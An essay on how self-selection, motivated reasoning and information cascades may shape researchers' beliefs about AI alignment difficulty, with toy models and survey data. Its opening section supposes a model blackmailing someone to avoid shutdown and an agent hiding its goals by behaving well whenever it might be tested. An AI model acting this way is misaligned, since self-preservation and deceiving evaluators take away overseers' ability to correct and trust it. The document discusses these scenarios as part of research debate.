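# Selection effects and motivated reasoning in researchers' beliefs about how hard AI alignment is

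## What alignment difficulty is, and which answer would suit whom

AI alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. People who work on it disagree widely about how hard it is. Some expect ordinary engineering to be enough. Others expect a long scientific effort with an uncertain outcome, and some think nobody can solve the problem before companies build the systems that need it. A person's difficulty belief is the set of probabilities they assign across this range of answers.

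Participants in the debate about alignment difficulty often accuse one another of believing whichever answer makes their own work look worthwhile. The accusation is hard to test, partly because it can mean several different things.

### An easy world and a hard world

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the strategy statement of the company that develops the Claude models, divides the range of possible difficulty into three kinds of scenario. In the optimistic ones, existing techniques are already largely sufficient. One such technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. In the pessimistic ones, nobody can control a system that is broadly more intelligent than people, so nobody should build one. The intermediate scenarios carry a real danger of catastrophe that a large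 enough scientific and engineering effort can avert. Chris Olah of Anthropic later drew the range as a graph with five labels. Researchers now use several of them as shorthand, saying that alignment might be as hard as building the steam engine, carrying out the Apollo programme, or solving the P versus NP problem in mathematics.

In a world where alignment is easy, testers might tell a model that its developer is about to shut it down, and the model might try to blackmail someone to prevent this. The testers could read the attempt in the transcript. Their colleagues would write training examples of better conduct, and the blackmail would stop and not come back in stronger models. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, described a similar sequence in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He reported that after fairly simple additions to the training data, this type of misbehaviour fell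 to essentially zero in the company's tests from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

In a hard world, the same company trains a system to run a business over long periods. The task rewards gathering money and influence, and the training produces an agent with goals of its own. The agent behaves well whenever it might be under test, because its developers would change those goals if they discovered them. Its plans are too complicated for a reviewer to follow, so no transcript reveals the fault and developers can't apply the repair that worked in the easy world. Evan Hubinger, an alignment team lead at Anthropic, described a threat of this kind in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). At the start of 2024 he had given it a 20–25% chance of being catastrophic, and in late 2025 it still concerned him most. He argued that developers had not yet encountered it because they had done so little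 training of that sort.

### Four explanations for a group's belief

Suppose the staff of an AI company think alignment is easier than independent researchers do. The staff may have better evidence, because they see unreleased models, internal test results, and whether attempted fixes work. If so, the disagreement reflects a difference in knowledge and should shrink once both groups have seen the same results. The independent researchers could also be the better informed group, if they have spent longer on arguments about systems that do not exist yet.

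The two groups may instead start from different assumptions, which statisticians call priors, and so read the same results differently. Hubinger and Leike work for the same company, so their employer doesn't explain why they disagree. Both think current models are fairly well aligned, and both say the hard part, overseeing systems whose work people can no longer follow, still lies ahead. Hubinger concludes that the evidence has done little to rule out a problem on the scale of the Apollo program. Leike concludes that alignment increasingly looks solvable, since people need only build a trustworthy model that is as good as they are at alignment research, and that model can take on the harder problem. Hubinger also likes this plan but doubts that it frees people from working on the hard parts themselves. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* was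 more optimistic than either, arguing that today's systems already show that intelligence need not look like ruthless optimisation, and that this is evidence about the hard part.

Selection effects come from who enters a group, who stays and who speaks for it. An engineer who thinks alignment is out of reach has a reason not to take a job training larger models, and one who thinks it trivial has little reason to spend a career on alignment. Self-selection occurs when people sort themselves this way, partly by what they already believe. Even if every member reasoned carefully before joining, the group's average belief will still be skewed, possibly by a lot.

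Motivated reasoning, finally, is a bias in the thinking itself. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, define it as being more likely to reach the conclusions one wants to reach. Seth Herd, who studied cognitive biases as a neuroscientist before he moved to alignment, describes it in *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* (2026) as a tendency to believe what is comfortable or useful, and he includes the comfort of agreeing with one's peers. It differs from lying, such as a spokesman's knowing exaggeration, because it is largely unconscious. It also differs from confirmation bias, which favours whatever a person already believes, whether or not they want it to be true. Because of confirmation bias, a researcher who believes alignment is out of reach can read each new result as further evidence for that belief, even while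 dreading that it is true.

All four can operate at once, and sorting opinions by job title will not separate them. Herd cites a 2025 proof by Little that covers cases where an observer has only a proxy for people's motives, such as party or employer, and does not know what they believed beforehand. In such cases, any pattern of opinion could also be produced by a hypothetical reasoner who has no motives, only different priors. Knowing when people formed their beliefs helps somewhat. A belief that someone held before taking the job points to selection. If their belief shifts afterwards towards what suits the employer, that fits motivated reasoning, but they may also have learned something at work.

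### The answer that would flatter each group

The philosopher Alex Worsnip, in *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory*, distinguishes two ways a belief can be convenient. Its truth may suit the believer, or it may be comfortable to hold whether or not it is true. Hardly anyone wants alignment to be out of reach, so wishful thinking is a poor explanation of pessimists' belief that it is. But someone who has given up a career to campaign for a halt to AI development may still find that belief easier to live with than its opposite.

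For each of five groups, the table lists the answer that would make the group's work look most worthwhile, or at least harmless. The entries are predictions about incentives, not reports of what each group's members believe.

| Group | Flattering answer | Why it suits them | Awkward answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities staff, who make AI systems more powerful | Easy | Their work brings benefits without serious danger | Hard, with no solution in sight |
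| Safety staff at AI companies | Solvable by work on frontier models | Working inside a company that builds such models becomes necessary | Already solved, or unsolvable at the company's pace |
| Independent safety researchers | Hard, but tractable by their own method | The method is needed and has a chance | Routine company training is enough, or no method is |
| Campaigners for a pause | Too hard in the time available | Only slowing or stopping development helps | Solvable on the current schedule |
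| Sceptics of existential risk | Not a real problem | Their criticism is right and attention belongs elsewhere | Strong evidence of dangerous goals in capable systems |

Published arguments often follow the pattern predicted in the table. Anthropic gave the need for safety research on frontier models as a major reason for existing. It offered reasons that readers can examine: some problems may appear only in systems near human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. It also said that safety research would probably have its largest effect in the intermediate scenarios. The company acknowledged that its work might bias it, but that remark was about its forecast of rapid AI progress, not about how hard alignment is. *How hard a problem is alignment* (2026) guesses that the work is 10–20% done and proposes to more than double the field's growth rate, which combines the "hard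 but tractable" answer with a request for resources. A reader's comment under *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* gives the campaigners' answer, that AI capabilities must slow down if alignment research cannot speed up.

None of these arguments is worse because its conclusion suits the person making it. The table is most useful for spotting people whose answers go against their own interests.

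### Why extreme pessimism does not flatter a technical researcher

Outsiders sometimes suppose that safety researchers gain from making the problem look as hard as possible. A small model suggests otherwise. Write p for the probability that alignment succeeds. The log-odds of success are the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), a scale that runs from minus infinity to plus infinity with zero at even odds. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), which is about humanity's chances of a very good future and not about alignment in particular, assumes that a unit of effort adds a fixed amount α to the log-odds, wherever they start. For small α the gain in probability is then approximately

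α · p(1−p).

The factor p(1−p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0475, about a fifth as much, at p = 0.05. A research programme that adds 0.1 to the log-odds of success raises a 50% chance to about 52.5%, but a 5% chance only to about 5.5%. At 1%, the same programme does roughly a twenty-fifth of the good it does at 50%. The formula is symmetrical, so a researcher who thinks success 95% likely has as little to contribute as one who thinks it 5% likely. The most flattering belief for a researcher is therefore that the odds are about even.

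A middling estimate suits a technical researcher better if they are also confident that the true p is near the middle. Suppose someone gives even odds to alignment being nearly hopeless (p = 0.05) and nearly guaranteed (p = 0.95). Their overall estimate is 50%, but effort does little in either case, and the average of p(1−p) is 0.0475 again. Forethought gives the general rule that the expected value of p(1−p) is the mean estimate times one minus itself, less the variance of the person's beliefs about p. So believing that nobody knows whether alignment is trivial or impossible is discouraging for a technical researcher, even though it sounds moderate.

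The model's weak point is α, which varies greatly between problems. A researcher can believe that success is unlikely and still think the work valuable if they believe their method moves the log-odds a lot. Motivated reasoning can therefore also affect how researchers judge their own methods. Someone can be pessimistic about the field but optimistic about one agenda within it, which is why the table includes the phrase "tractable by their own method".

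The history of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that took up the alignment problem around 2003, fits the model fairly well. In a strategy update, MIRI (2024) described a decade of mostly technical priorities, with theoretical research from 2013 and a more engineering-heavy programme from 2017 to 2020, and then made policy and communications its top focus. Harlan (2024), in *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter*, explained that the institute had become increasingly pessimistic that humanity would solve alignment in time. This pessimism removed the main reason for MIRI's established work and suits its new work much better, but by this account the belief came before the change of work. As Herd notes, a reputation for facing grim conclusions can also be a reward, and the formula leaves that out.

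### Catastrophe estimates are not difficulty beliefs

Few surveys include a direct question about how hard alignment is. Most of the data are catastrophe estimates, meaning stated probabilities that AI will cause human extinction or permanently disempower humanity. These estimates depend on how hard alignment is, but also on how soon powerful systems arrive, who deploys them, and what governments do.

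Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe depend on much more than technical difficulty, as two well-known models that Herd compares show. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six steps: people develop advanced AI, they give it dangerous levels of power, it has misaligned goals, nobody corrects this, it seeks power, and an existential catastrophe follows. He got about 5%. Nate Soares of MIRI instead listed three things that must go right: the state of the world has to allow a good outcome, technical alignment has to be solved well enough, and the organisations in charge have to use the result well. He put the chance of catastrophe above 90%, but only one of his three conditions concerns technical difficulty. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he called the usual explanation of his pessimism, that he thinks the problem extraordinarily difficult on a purely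 technical level, "flatly false". He thinks a big part of the trouble is that almost nobody works on the obstacles he considers central.

Others also separate the two quantities. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* responds to Hubinger's confidence about the easier worlds by pointing to governments and developers that do not take the risk seriously enough. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, thinks that political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety could together bring the risk from misalignment down to 7%. He describes the risk as "very elastic to how much people try".

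In an invented example, two people each see a 40% chance that alignment remains unsolved when the systems that need it become possible to build. The first thinks developers would then probably deploy anyway (90%) and nobody would contain the damage (90%), which puts the chance of catastrophe at about 32%. The second expects governments to hold most such systems back, and gives deployment a 30% chance and uncontained damage a 50% chance, which puts catastrophe at 6%. A survey of catastrophe estimates would record a fivefold disagreement between them, even though they agree on how hard alignment is. If the first worked for a campaign group and the second for an AI company, this would look like bias about alignment, when they actually disagree about politics.

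### What a convenient belief proves

Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that a claim is false because of why someone believes it. Alignment may be easy even if every engineer who says so owns shares in an AI company, or unachievable even if everyone who says so raises money by saying it.

Worsnip argues that a belief's convenience is some evidence of motivated reasoning, which is in turn some evidence that the belief is not fully supported. He concludes that a person who learns their belief is convenient should become somewhat less confident in it, though not necessarily give it up. His opponents reject this conclusion. They hold that a belief deserves as much confidence as the arguments for it actually warrant, regardless of its convenience. Another philosopher, Roger White, has asked why a disagreement should be more troubling when it follows people's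 backgrounds or interests than when it is randomly distributed. Worsnip replies that such a pattern makes motivated reasoning more likely on both sides of the dispute.

That reply loses some of its force when people choose their jobs by their beliefs, because self-selection would produce the same pattern even if nobody reasoned badly. Worsnip's leading example is a billionaire who concludes that income tax is theft. The billionaire did not become rich by first holding that view, whereas many safety researchers and campaigners took up their work because of what they already believed. The charge of motivated reasoning is also very easy to make. Linchuan Zhang made it against his own movement in *The motivated reasoning critique of effective altruism* (2021), while conceding that it belongs to a class of arguments that seem to apply to almost anything.

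Even a completely biased source gives no support to the opposite view. If a company would call alignment easy whether or not it was, its statement carries no information, and a listener should rely on the other evidence. A speaker's bias matters less when the claim can be checked. Hubinger's argument about long-horizon training can be checked against what happens when developers do more of it, and his employer has no bearing on the result. His employer matters more for his percentages, because a reader has to take them partly on trust.

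## How self-selection alone can shift a group's average belief

Readers who can't check a researcher's percentages often rely on the average view in the researcher's field instead. A small model illustrates how far self-selection alone could move that average.

### Sorting one population by belief

Suppose a large population of informed people each estimate the probability of catastrophe. Their estimates follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, on the log-odds scale, with a median of 5% and a standard deviation of 1.5. About two thirds of the estimates then fall between 1.2% and 19%. These inputs are illustrative and don't come from a survey.

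Suppose people join the field of AI safety only if their estimate is more than one standard deviation above the median, which means above 19%. Roughly 16% of the population qualifies. When a normal distribution is cut off at that point, the average of the upper part lies φ(1)/(1 − Φ(1)) ≈ 1.525 standard deviations above the original centre. Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the share of it below a given point. Since 5% is −2.944 in log-odds, the joiners' mean is

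−2.944 + 1.5 × 1.525 ≈ −0.66,

which corresponds to a probability of about 34%. Their median is about 30%. An outsider who surveyed the field would find far more worry there than in the population it came from, although nobody had reasoned badly or even changed their mind.

The effect is larger when people disagreed more beforehand. With a standard deviation of 0.75 instead of 1.5, the same rule gives the joiners a mean of only 14%. Selection can shift a group's average most on questions where evidence is thin and opinions vary widely, as they do about alignment.

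Optimists can sort themselves in the same way. If an AI company attracted only people more than one standard deviation below the median, its staff's mean log-odds would correspond to about 0.5%. Both shifts change the odds by roughly a factor of ten, but the safety field moves by 29 percentage points and the company by less than five. Anyone comparing percentages will therefore notice the pessimists' selection and may miss the optimists'.

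AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* applied similar reasoning to forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. It assumed that a person's forecast depends partly on knowledge and partly on other things, such as general optimism, and that optimists are more likely to enter the field. It estimated that this biases the field's forecasts by decades. Progress since then has mostly supported the optimists' forecasts, so a self-selected group can still be right.

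### Better evidence would look the same

A sharp cut-off is unrealistic, so suppose instead that a person's chance of joining is proportional to the odds they give. This shifts the whole bell curve up by its variance, 1.5² = 2.25, and leaves its standard deviation at 1.5. The field's median becomes 33%.

Now suppose people join by lottery, then all learn something on the job that is about 9.5 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, everyone's log-odds rise by ln 9.5, which is also 2.25. The field's median is again 33%, and its standard deviation in log-odds is again 1.5. Self-selection and learning produce the same distribution of beliefs here, so no survey of the field's current beliefs can distinguish them.

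AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* gives a real example of this difficulty. Researchers who worked on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, expected it sooner than other AI researchers did. They might have been overoptimistic about their own project, close enough to the work to see what was coming, or already optimistic when they entered the field. AI Impacts remarks that there are "perhaps too many plausible explanations".

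Records of people's estimates from before they joined would help distinguish self-selection from the lottery case. In the lottery case, new recruits arrive with a median of 5% and move to 33%, while under self-selection they arrive at 33% and stay there. Researchers could also show the insiders' evidence to outsiders and see whether their estimates move as far. People who entered for unrelated reasons are useful too, such as an engineer whose employer transferred her to a safety team in a reorganisation. If she ends up agreeing with her new colleagues, self-selection can't be the reason, but evidence or social pressure could be. Many recruits will have read the main arguments before they applied, so a high estimate on the first day may already be a response to evidence and isn't enough to establish self-selection.

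### What an outsider should conclude from "it is hard"

An outsider who hears a safety researcher call alignment hard needs to know how much more likely the researcher would be to say so if it were true than if it were false. Suppose self-selection has filled the field with people who would say "hard" with probability 0.9 if alignment is hard and 0.8 if it is easy. Hearing one of them say "hard" should then multiply the outsider's odds that alignment is hard by 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, which moves someone who started at 50% to about 53%.

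The less expected answer is more informative. The same researcher would say "easy" with probability 0.1 in the hard world and 0.2 in the easy one, so hearing "easy" doubles the odds that alignment is easy and raises the outsider's probability of that from 50% to 67%. If the speaker were an AI company engineer who is inclined to say "easy" in either world, "hard" would be the more informative answer.

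Polling more researchers has limited value because nobody knows precisely how strong self-selection is. If a hundred researchers answered independently, about 90 would say "hard" in the hard world and about 80 would in the easy world. An outsider who knew both rates could usually tell which world they were in. If the outsider doesn't know the rates, a count of 90 could mean that alignment is hard, or that it is easy and the field attracts slightly more pessimists than the outsider assumed.

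### People who leave, and people who never write

So far the model has removed only people with low estimates. People who think the problem is hopeless also have a reason to leave research, as MIRI did when it turned to policy and communications. Suppose everyone in the model with an estimate above 50% leaves research to campaign for a halt to AI development. The last column of the table gives each group's mean log-odds as a probability.

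| Group in the model | Members' estimates | Share of population | Group mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never join the field | Below 19% | 84% | 3% |
| Do alignment research | 19% to 50% | 13% | 29% |
| Leave research to campaign | Above 50% | 2.5% | 64% |

Each group's average belief now suits its own work, and an observer might easily accuse all three of motivated reasoning. Losing the most pessimistic people lowers the researchers' average only from 34% to 29%, because few people were that pessimistic. It affects the range of opinion more, because none of the remaining researchers thinks the work is futile.

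It is harder to notice when sceptics leave. Suppose an argument for catastrophe has five steps, each of which convinces 80% of the readers who reach it. Readers who reject a step stop there and return to their own work. About a third of readers finish (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%), and all of them accept the conclusion. A defender can then truthfully say that everyone who has engaged with the whole argument agrees with it, but the same would be true of a flawed argument that lost readers at the same rate. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) draws attention to Philip Trammell's essay of the same name. It also passes on a suggestion that groups can use a belief to decide whom to exclude, in which case the remaining doubters do not leave by choice.

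Time spent on a subject is still some evidence of knowledge. Most people who dismiss a problem after an hour know less about it than those who study it for years, and a reader who gave up at step two of an argument may have missed a good answer to their objection at step four. But a person who thinks the risk is small has little reason to build the record of work on it that would make others treat them as an expert.

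Employers and funders can strengthen the sorting without any dishonesty. An interviewer who takes concern about AI as a sign of good judgement will hire concerned people, and will later notice that all the colleagues whose judgement she respects are concerned. In the critique of his own movement, Linchuan Zhang illustrated the effect of money with an election in which all donations are anonymous. No politician changes a view to please a donor, but donations still help some candidates more than others, so the winners' opinions end up closer to the donors' than they would have been without the donations.

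Even within the field, not everyone publishes an estimate. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes a hypothetical in which ten authors write books about the year 2050, each expecting AI in a different decade of the century. Only those who expect it before 2050 mention it, so anyone collecting predictions finds only the early ones. Similarly, someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% has little to write about. If researchers in the model also publish in proportion to the square root of the odds they give, the median published estimate is about 61%, while the median across the whole field is 33%. High estimates can also go unpublished, since an academic or official with a very high one may keep quiet for fear of sounding strange.

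### The arguments that reach a reader

Readers who ignore everyone's percentages and judge only the arguments are still partly exposed to self-selection, as Zhang's critique explains, because it affects which arguments they hear. He asks the reader to imagine a hundred intelligent people whose opinions about cryptocurrency are noisy but unbiased. A poll of all hundred would be informative, but in practice the reader hears from the believers who went to work in the industry and from a few eccentric critics, because the others have no reason to write about it. A friend of Zhang's who traded cryptocurrency had noticed that most start-ups in the business made sense only if bitcoin was going to rise at least fivefold, so their staff would consist almost entirely of people who expected such a rise.

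Self-selection also affects which analyses get written. Five studies of a medical device are more reliable than one if their authors have unrelated biases. But if all five authors studied the device because they already believed in it, or because its maker paid them, their errors lean the same way and averaging doesn't remove them. In the alignment debate, people who think the problem is hard may spend years refining the case for that view, while someone who finds the case weak may write one critical essay and move on. AI companies can also pay people to argue the opposite. Even a reader who has no stake in the question and weighs every published argument fairly is working from a skewed collection.

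Zhang noted that selection biases a group's conclusions only when the selected trait is related to those conclusions. If a movement's leaders all shared a star sign, for example, that would be a selection effect, but it would not bias what they concluded. He also agreed with a commenter that his examples of bias were themselves selected, and he thought his theoretical case was stronger than his evidence. Selection distorts the overall balance of arguments more than it weakens any single argument, because readers can check a written argument regardless of who supplied it but can't check arguments nobody wrote down.

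In the discussion of his essay, Zhang pointed out that a similar bias can arise without any motive when one person chooses between options. A researcher who roughly assesses twenty research agendas and takes up the one that looks most promising has probably overrated it. If all twenty are equally good, her choice will on average look better than it is by about 1.9 standard deviations of her assessment error. This is known as the optimiser's curse. She may then sincerely believe that alignment is hard but tractable by her method, and a reviewer who finds that assessment too optimistic has not shown that she wanted it to be true.

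### Counting one opinion several times

The figures so far are based on independent opinions, but researchers listen to one another. Suppose Anna has seen a result that is three times as likely if alignment is hard as if it is easy. Starting from even odds, she gets 3 to 1 and says there is a 75% chance that alignment is hard. Ben has no evidence of his own, but he trusts Anna and also says 75%. Carla has no evidence either, but she mistakes Anna's and Ben's opinions for independent evidence, so she multiplies 3 by 3 and gets odds of 9 to 1, or 90%. David has a result that is equally strong evidence that alignment is easy. He combines it with Carla's 9 to 1 odds, gets 3 to 1, and says 75%.

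The four have now announced probabilities between 75% and 90%, but their combined evidence is one result on each side, which supports 50%. In what economists call an information cascade, people follow earlier opinions so closely that their own evidence no longer shows in what they say or do. David's result is the main evidence lost here, because anyone who hears only that he leans towards "hard" will count him as further support for Anna.

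Cascades and self-selection reinforce each other. People who entered the field early supply the opinions that start a cascade, and newcomers who find those opinions implausible are less likely to stay and contradict them. Staff at an AI company could talk one another into optimism in the same way.

### Philosophers of religion as a test case

Philosophy of religion is a real field in which specialists' beliefs differ sharply from those of the rest of the profession. *Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (De Cruz 2018) compiles the survey figures. In the first PhilPapers survey, a large poll of professional philosophers, 72.3% of specialists in philosophy of religion were theists, against 11.6% of other philosophers. Two later surveys found 73.1% against 23.9%, and 60.5% against 15%. Across the three surveys, the specialists' odds of being theists were about nine to twenty times those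 of other philosophers. The tenfold shift in the model therefore isn't unreasonably large, although it concerned how strongly people believe something and these surveys count believers.

Philosophers disagree about how to interpret the gap. Draper and Nichols, whose charge De Cruz examines, held that cognitive bias and group influence affect philosophy of religion more than other branches of philosophy. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* objects to citing the whole profession against theism. About 67% of philosophers in the 2020 PhilPapers survey accepted or leaned towards atheism, but the essay argues that this does not settle what the relevant experts think. An outsider deciding whether to trust safety researchers or AI researchers in general faces the same choice between specialists who may be self-selected and generalists who may not have studied the question.

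De Cruz analysed survey answers from 139 philosophers of religion, of whom 43.9% gave their religious upbringing or identity as a reason for specialising. Only 7.2% mentioned a wish to defend or spread their views. Seventeen respondents had gone from religious belief to atheism or agnosticism, and 13 had gone the other way. Because slightly more had lost belief than gained it, the field's theist majority probably came mostly from who entered, rather than from work in the field. In the PhilPapers surveys, most net changes in opinion among philosophers who answered in both 2009 and 2020 were also small, below two percentage points. However, De Cruz's survey missed anyone who lost their faith and then left the field.

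Of the 33 atheists and agnostics in her sample, 12 had once been believers, which suggests that people rarely take up the subject if religion never mattered to them.

De Cruz concluded that self-selection alone gives an individual philosopher no reason to revise a belief. This is compatible with the outsider's small update in the likelihood example. A philosopher can examine her own reasons, which are no worse for her learning that many colleagues share her upbringing, while an outsider who only counts how many philosophers hold the belief has no other evidence. De Cruz also thought prejudice a smaller problem than critics suppose, since just 18% reported little or no change in their religious views. That inference is weaker, because another 16.5% said their views had become better grounded or more sophisticated, and a person with strong confirmation bias would probably report the same thing.

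She worried more about what she called constraint. Philosophers of religion mostly come from Christian or secular Western backgrounds, and they rarely examine views other than Christian theism, a generic theism and scientific naturalism. She compared this to choosing carefully among three answers to a puzzle and then learning that missing pages had listed thirty. Even someone who had reasoned perfectly about the three should become less confident in their choice. Alignment researchers would have the same problem if they had entered the field with similar pictures of what advanced AI would be like, and interviewing each of them about their reasoning would not reveal it.

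The comparison holds best for why people enter each field and who employs them. In both, holding a certain belief makes the subject seem worth a career. Some employers also have a view on the subject. Thirty percent of De Cruz's respondents worked at faith-based institutions, and many alignment researchers work for companies or nonprofits with a declared position on AI.

The comparison with philosophy of religion is weaker on how people come to their beliefs. Many philosophers of religion were believers long before they read a philosophical argument for God's existence, but few people grow up in a household with a position on AI alignment. A recruit who arrives with a high catastrophe estimate has probably reached it by reading arguments or watching what AI systems do. Some of what looks like self-selection is therefore a response to evidence, even if temperament influences who finds the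 arguments persuasive. The fields also differ in who leaves, because a researcher who is certain that alignment is hopeless has a strong reason to quit and a philosopher who is certain that God exists does not.

The largest difference is that alignment researchers can test some of their predictions by experiment. Repeated results should weaken the beliefs people brought to the field, at least about current systems. Researchers are still in much the same position as the philosophers on systems nobody has built yet.

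## What surveys show when answers are split by occupation and employer

Several surveys have reported the answers of philosophers of religion separately from those of other philosophers, but comparable figures for AI are scarcer. AI surveys usually record whether a researcher works at a university or in industry, but rarely which company or institute. In these surveys, people who work on AI safety answer very differently from other AI researchers, while university and industry researchers give similar answers.

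### Safety researchers, academics and industry staff

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey emailed to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. It received 111 responses (about 10%). Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average rating in each occupation for six of them. AGI here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

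| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
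| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

When asked whether catastrophic risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.7 points lower than academics. That is a large difference compared with the standard deviation of 1.19 across the whole sample, but the safety group appears to have had only seven respondents, because every average in its column is a whole number of sevenths (1.57 is 11/7). Most of them came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, which also funded the study. Chance is unlikely to explain so wide a gap, even in a group of seven, but safety researchers elsewhere might answer differently.

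The industry averages are all multiples of 1/14, so they probably come from 14 people. With so few respondents, the 0.3-point gap between industry staff and academics on the same statement is smaller than the expected random error. Industry staff were also the group most inclined to reject the claim that safety work wastes time, which is the opposite of what one would expect if they had an interest in dismissing the subject.

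None of the nine statements is about how hard alignment is, but the ones about switching systems off and about self-preservation come closest. The three groups nearly agree on whether advanced systems will develop drives to preserve themselves, but safety researchers are about a point and a half less confident that people could always turn off a misbehaving system. On this evidence, safety researchers differ from their colleagues more in how well they expect people to cope with AI's behavior than in how they expect AI to behave.

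### Whether knowledge causes concern

Field also asked respondents how well they knew four terms from the alignment literature. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Another was scalable oversight, or methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents who knew that term, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

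Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. The same figures also fit the reverse explanation, that people who are already worried read about the subject and people who find the risk implausible don't.

The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the view that risks are overstated was also weak, at −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The seven safety researchers alone could produce nearly all of this correlation. If their familiarity averaged two standard deviations above everyone else's, which is plausible for people who use these terms at work, the overall correlation would be about −0.2 even if familiarity and this view were unrelated among the other respondents.

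An experiment within the survey could in principle have separated the two explanations. Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts and then had them rate the statements again. Three of the texts were warnings about technology, by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the different texts had similar effects. This is mild evidence against the idea that exposure to the arguments makes people worried. But only 87 people continued past the reading, and reading an excerpt for five minutes is very different from studying the subject for years, as safety researchers do.

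### Answers by employer in 2021

The clearest survey figures broken down by named employer are more than five years old. In May 2021 a MIRI employee sent a short questionnaire to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 of them (38%) replied. The recipients were staff of MIRI, the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind, research centres at Oxford and Berkeley, and the funder Open Philanthropy, plus some people who had recently left OpenAI.

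The survey's 44 respondents estimated how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. The median answer was 30%. The mean was 80% among MIRI staff and about 21% among OpenAI staff. However, only five respondents identified themselves as MIRI staff, 17 named no employer, and none named DeepMind.

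A companion question shows why beliefs about the difficulty of alignment are hard to measure. Respondents estimated the chance that the future would be drastically worse because humanity had done too little technical safety research, compared with a world in which, for example, ten thousand top researchers had worked on the problem for 200 years. Someone who thinks alignment is easy will give a low answer, but so will someone who thinks it is impossible, because even that effort would fail. One respondent put 20% on this and 90% on the question about AI systems not doing what people wanted, explaining that technical research was necessary but nowhere near sufficient.

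In 2017, the organiser predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five of these organisations would assign a probability above 10% to a claim much like the companion question. Of the 19 respondents from those organisations who did technical or strategy research, 11 (58%) did so. The organiser published the failed prediction and suggested that the field had partly changed in the meantime. Being surrounded by pessimistic colleagues may also have led the organiser to overestimate how common their view was elsewhere.

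Another team surveyed similar groups and published lower estimates the same year. Its 75 respondents gave a median of 10% and a mean of 23% for an existential catastrophe due to AI, although the question included deliberate misuse as well as misalignment, which should have raised the estimates. The two teams discussed several possible explanations. One was that MIRI staff made up 19% of respondents who named an employer in the MIRI employee's survey, compared with 2% in the other. That can't be the whole explanation, because the first survey's median was still 26% after excluding MIRI staff and everyone who named no employer.

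The two questionnaires also had different answer formats. The MIRI employee let people type in any probability. The other team offered a list that started with the smallest values and had 14 options below 10% but only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal. "Drastically worse" may also have sounded less severe than "existential catastrophe", and some respondents probably knew that the MIRI employee was a pessimist. Social pressure could also lower answers. One person who took the other team's survey recalled feeling odd about giving 65% when they expected respected colleagues to say 10%. Nobody tested these explanations against each other, so some unknown part of the threefold difference between the medians does not reflect what the respondents believed.

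### What safety leaders would fund

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the existential risk field, surveyed people who were about to attend. The published results cover the 59 who agreed to share their answers and include no response rate. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25% and the mean was 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%.

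The safety leaders surveyed leaned slightly towards spending less on work against a takeover by misaligned AI, contrary to what one would expect if they exaggerated the danger to attract resources. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), their average answer was −0.14, compared with +0.78 for work against people using AI to seize power. When asked to pick up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% picked technical AI safety research, which came 10th of 14 options, behind advocacy, policy and governance, and relations between China and the United States.

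This counts against a crude version of the charge, in which safety people always ask for more of whatever they are known for. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because the organisers did not publish the answers by occupation. If many of the 59 respondents run policy or advocacy organisations, they favoured their own work by ranking advocacy and policy first. The wording may also have confused people. Some seem to have assumed a fixed budget, where more for one cause meant less for another, while others may have voted for more of everything. The slight lean against work on misaligned AI came almost entirely from people who expected AGI after 2032, so it may reflect views about timing rather than difficulty.

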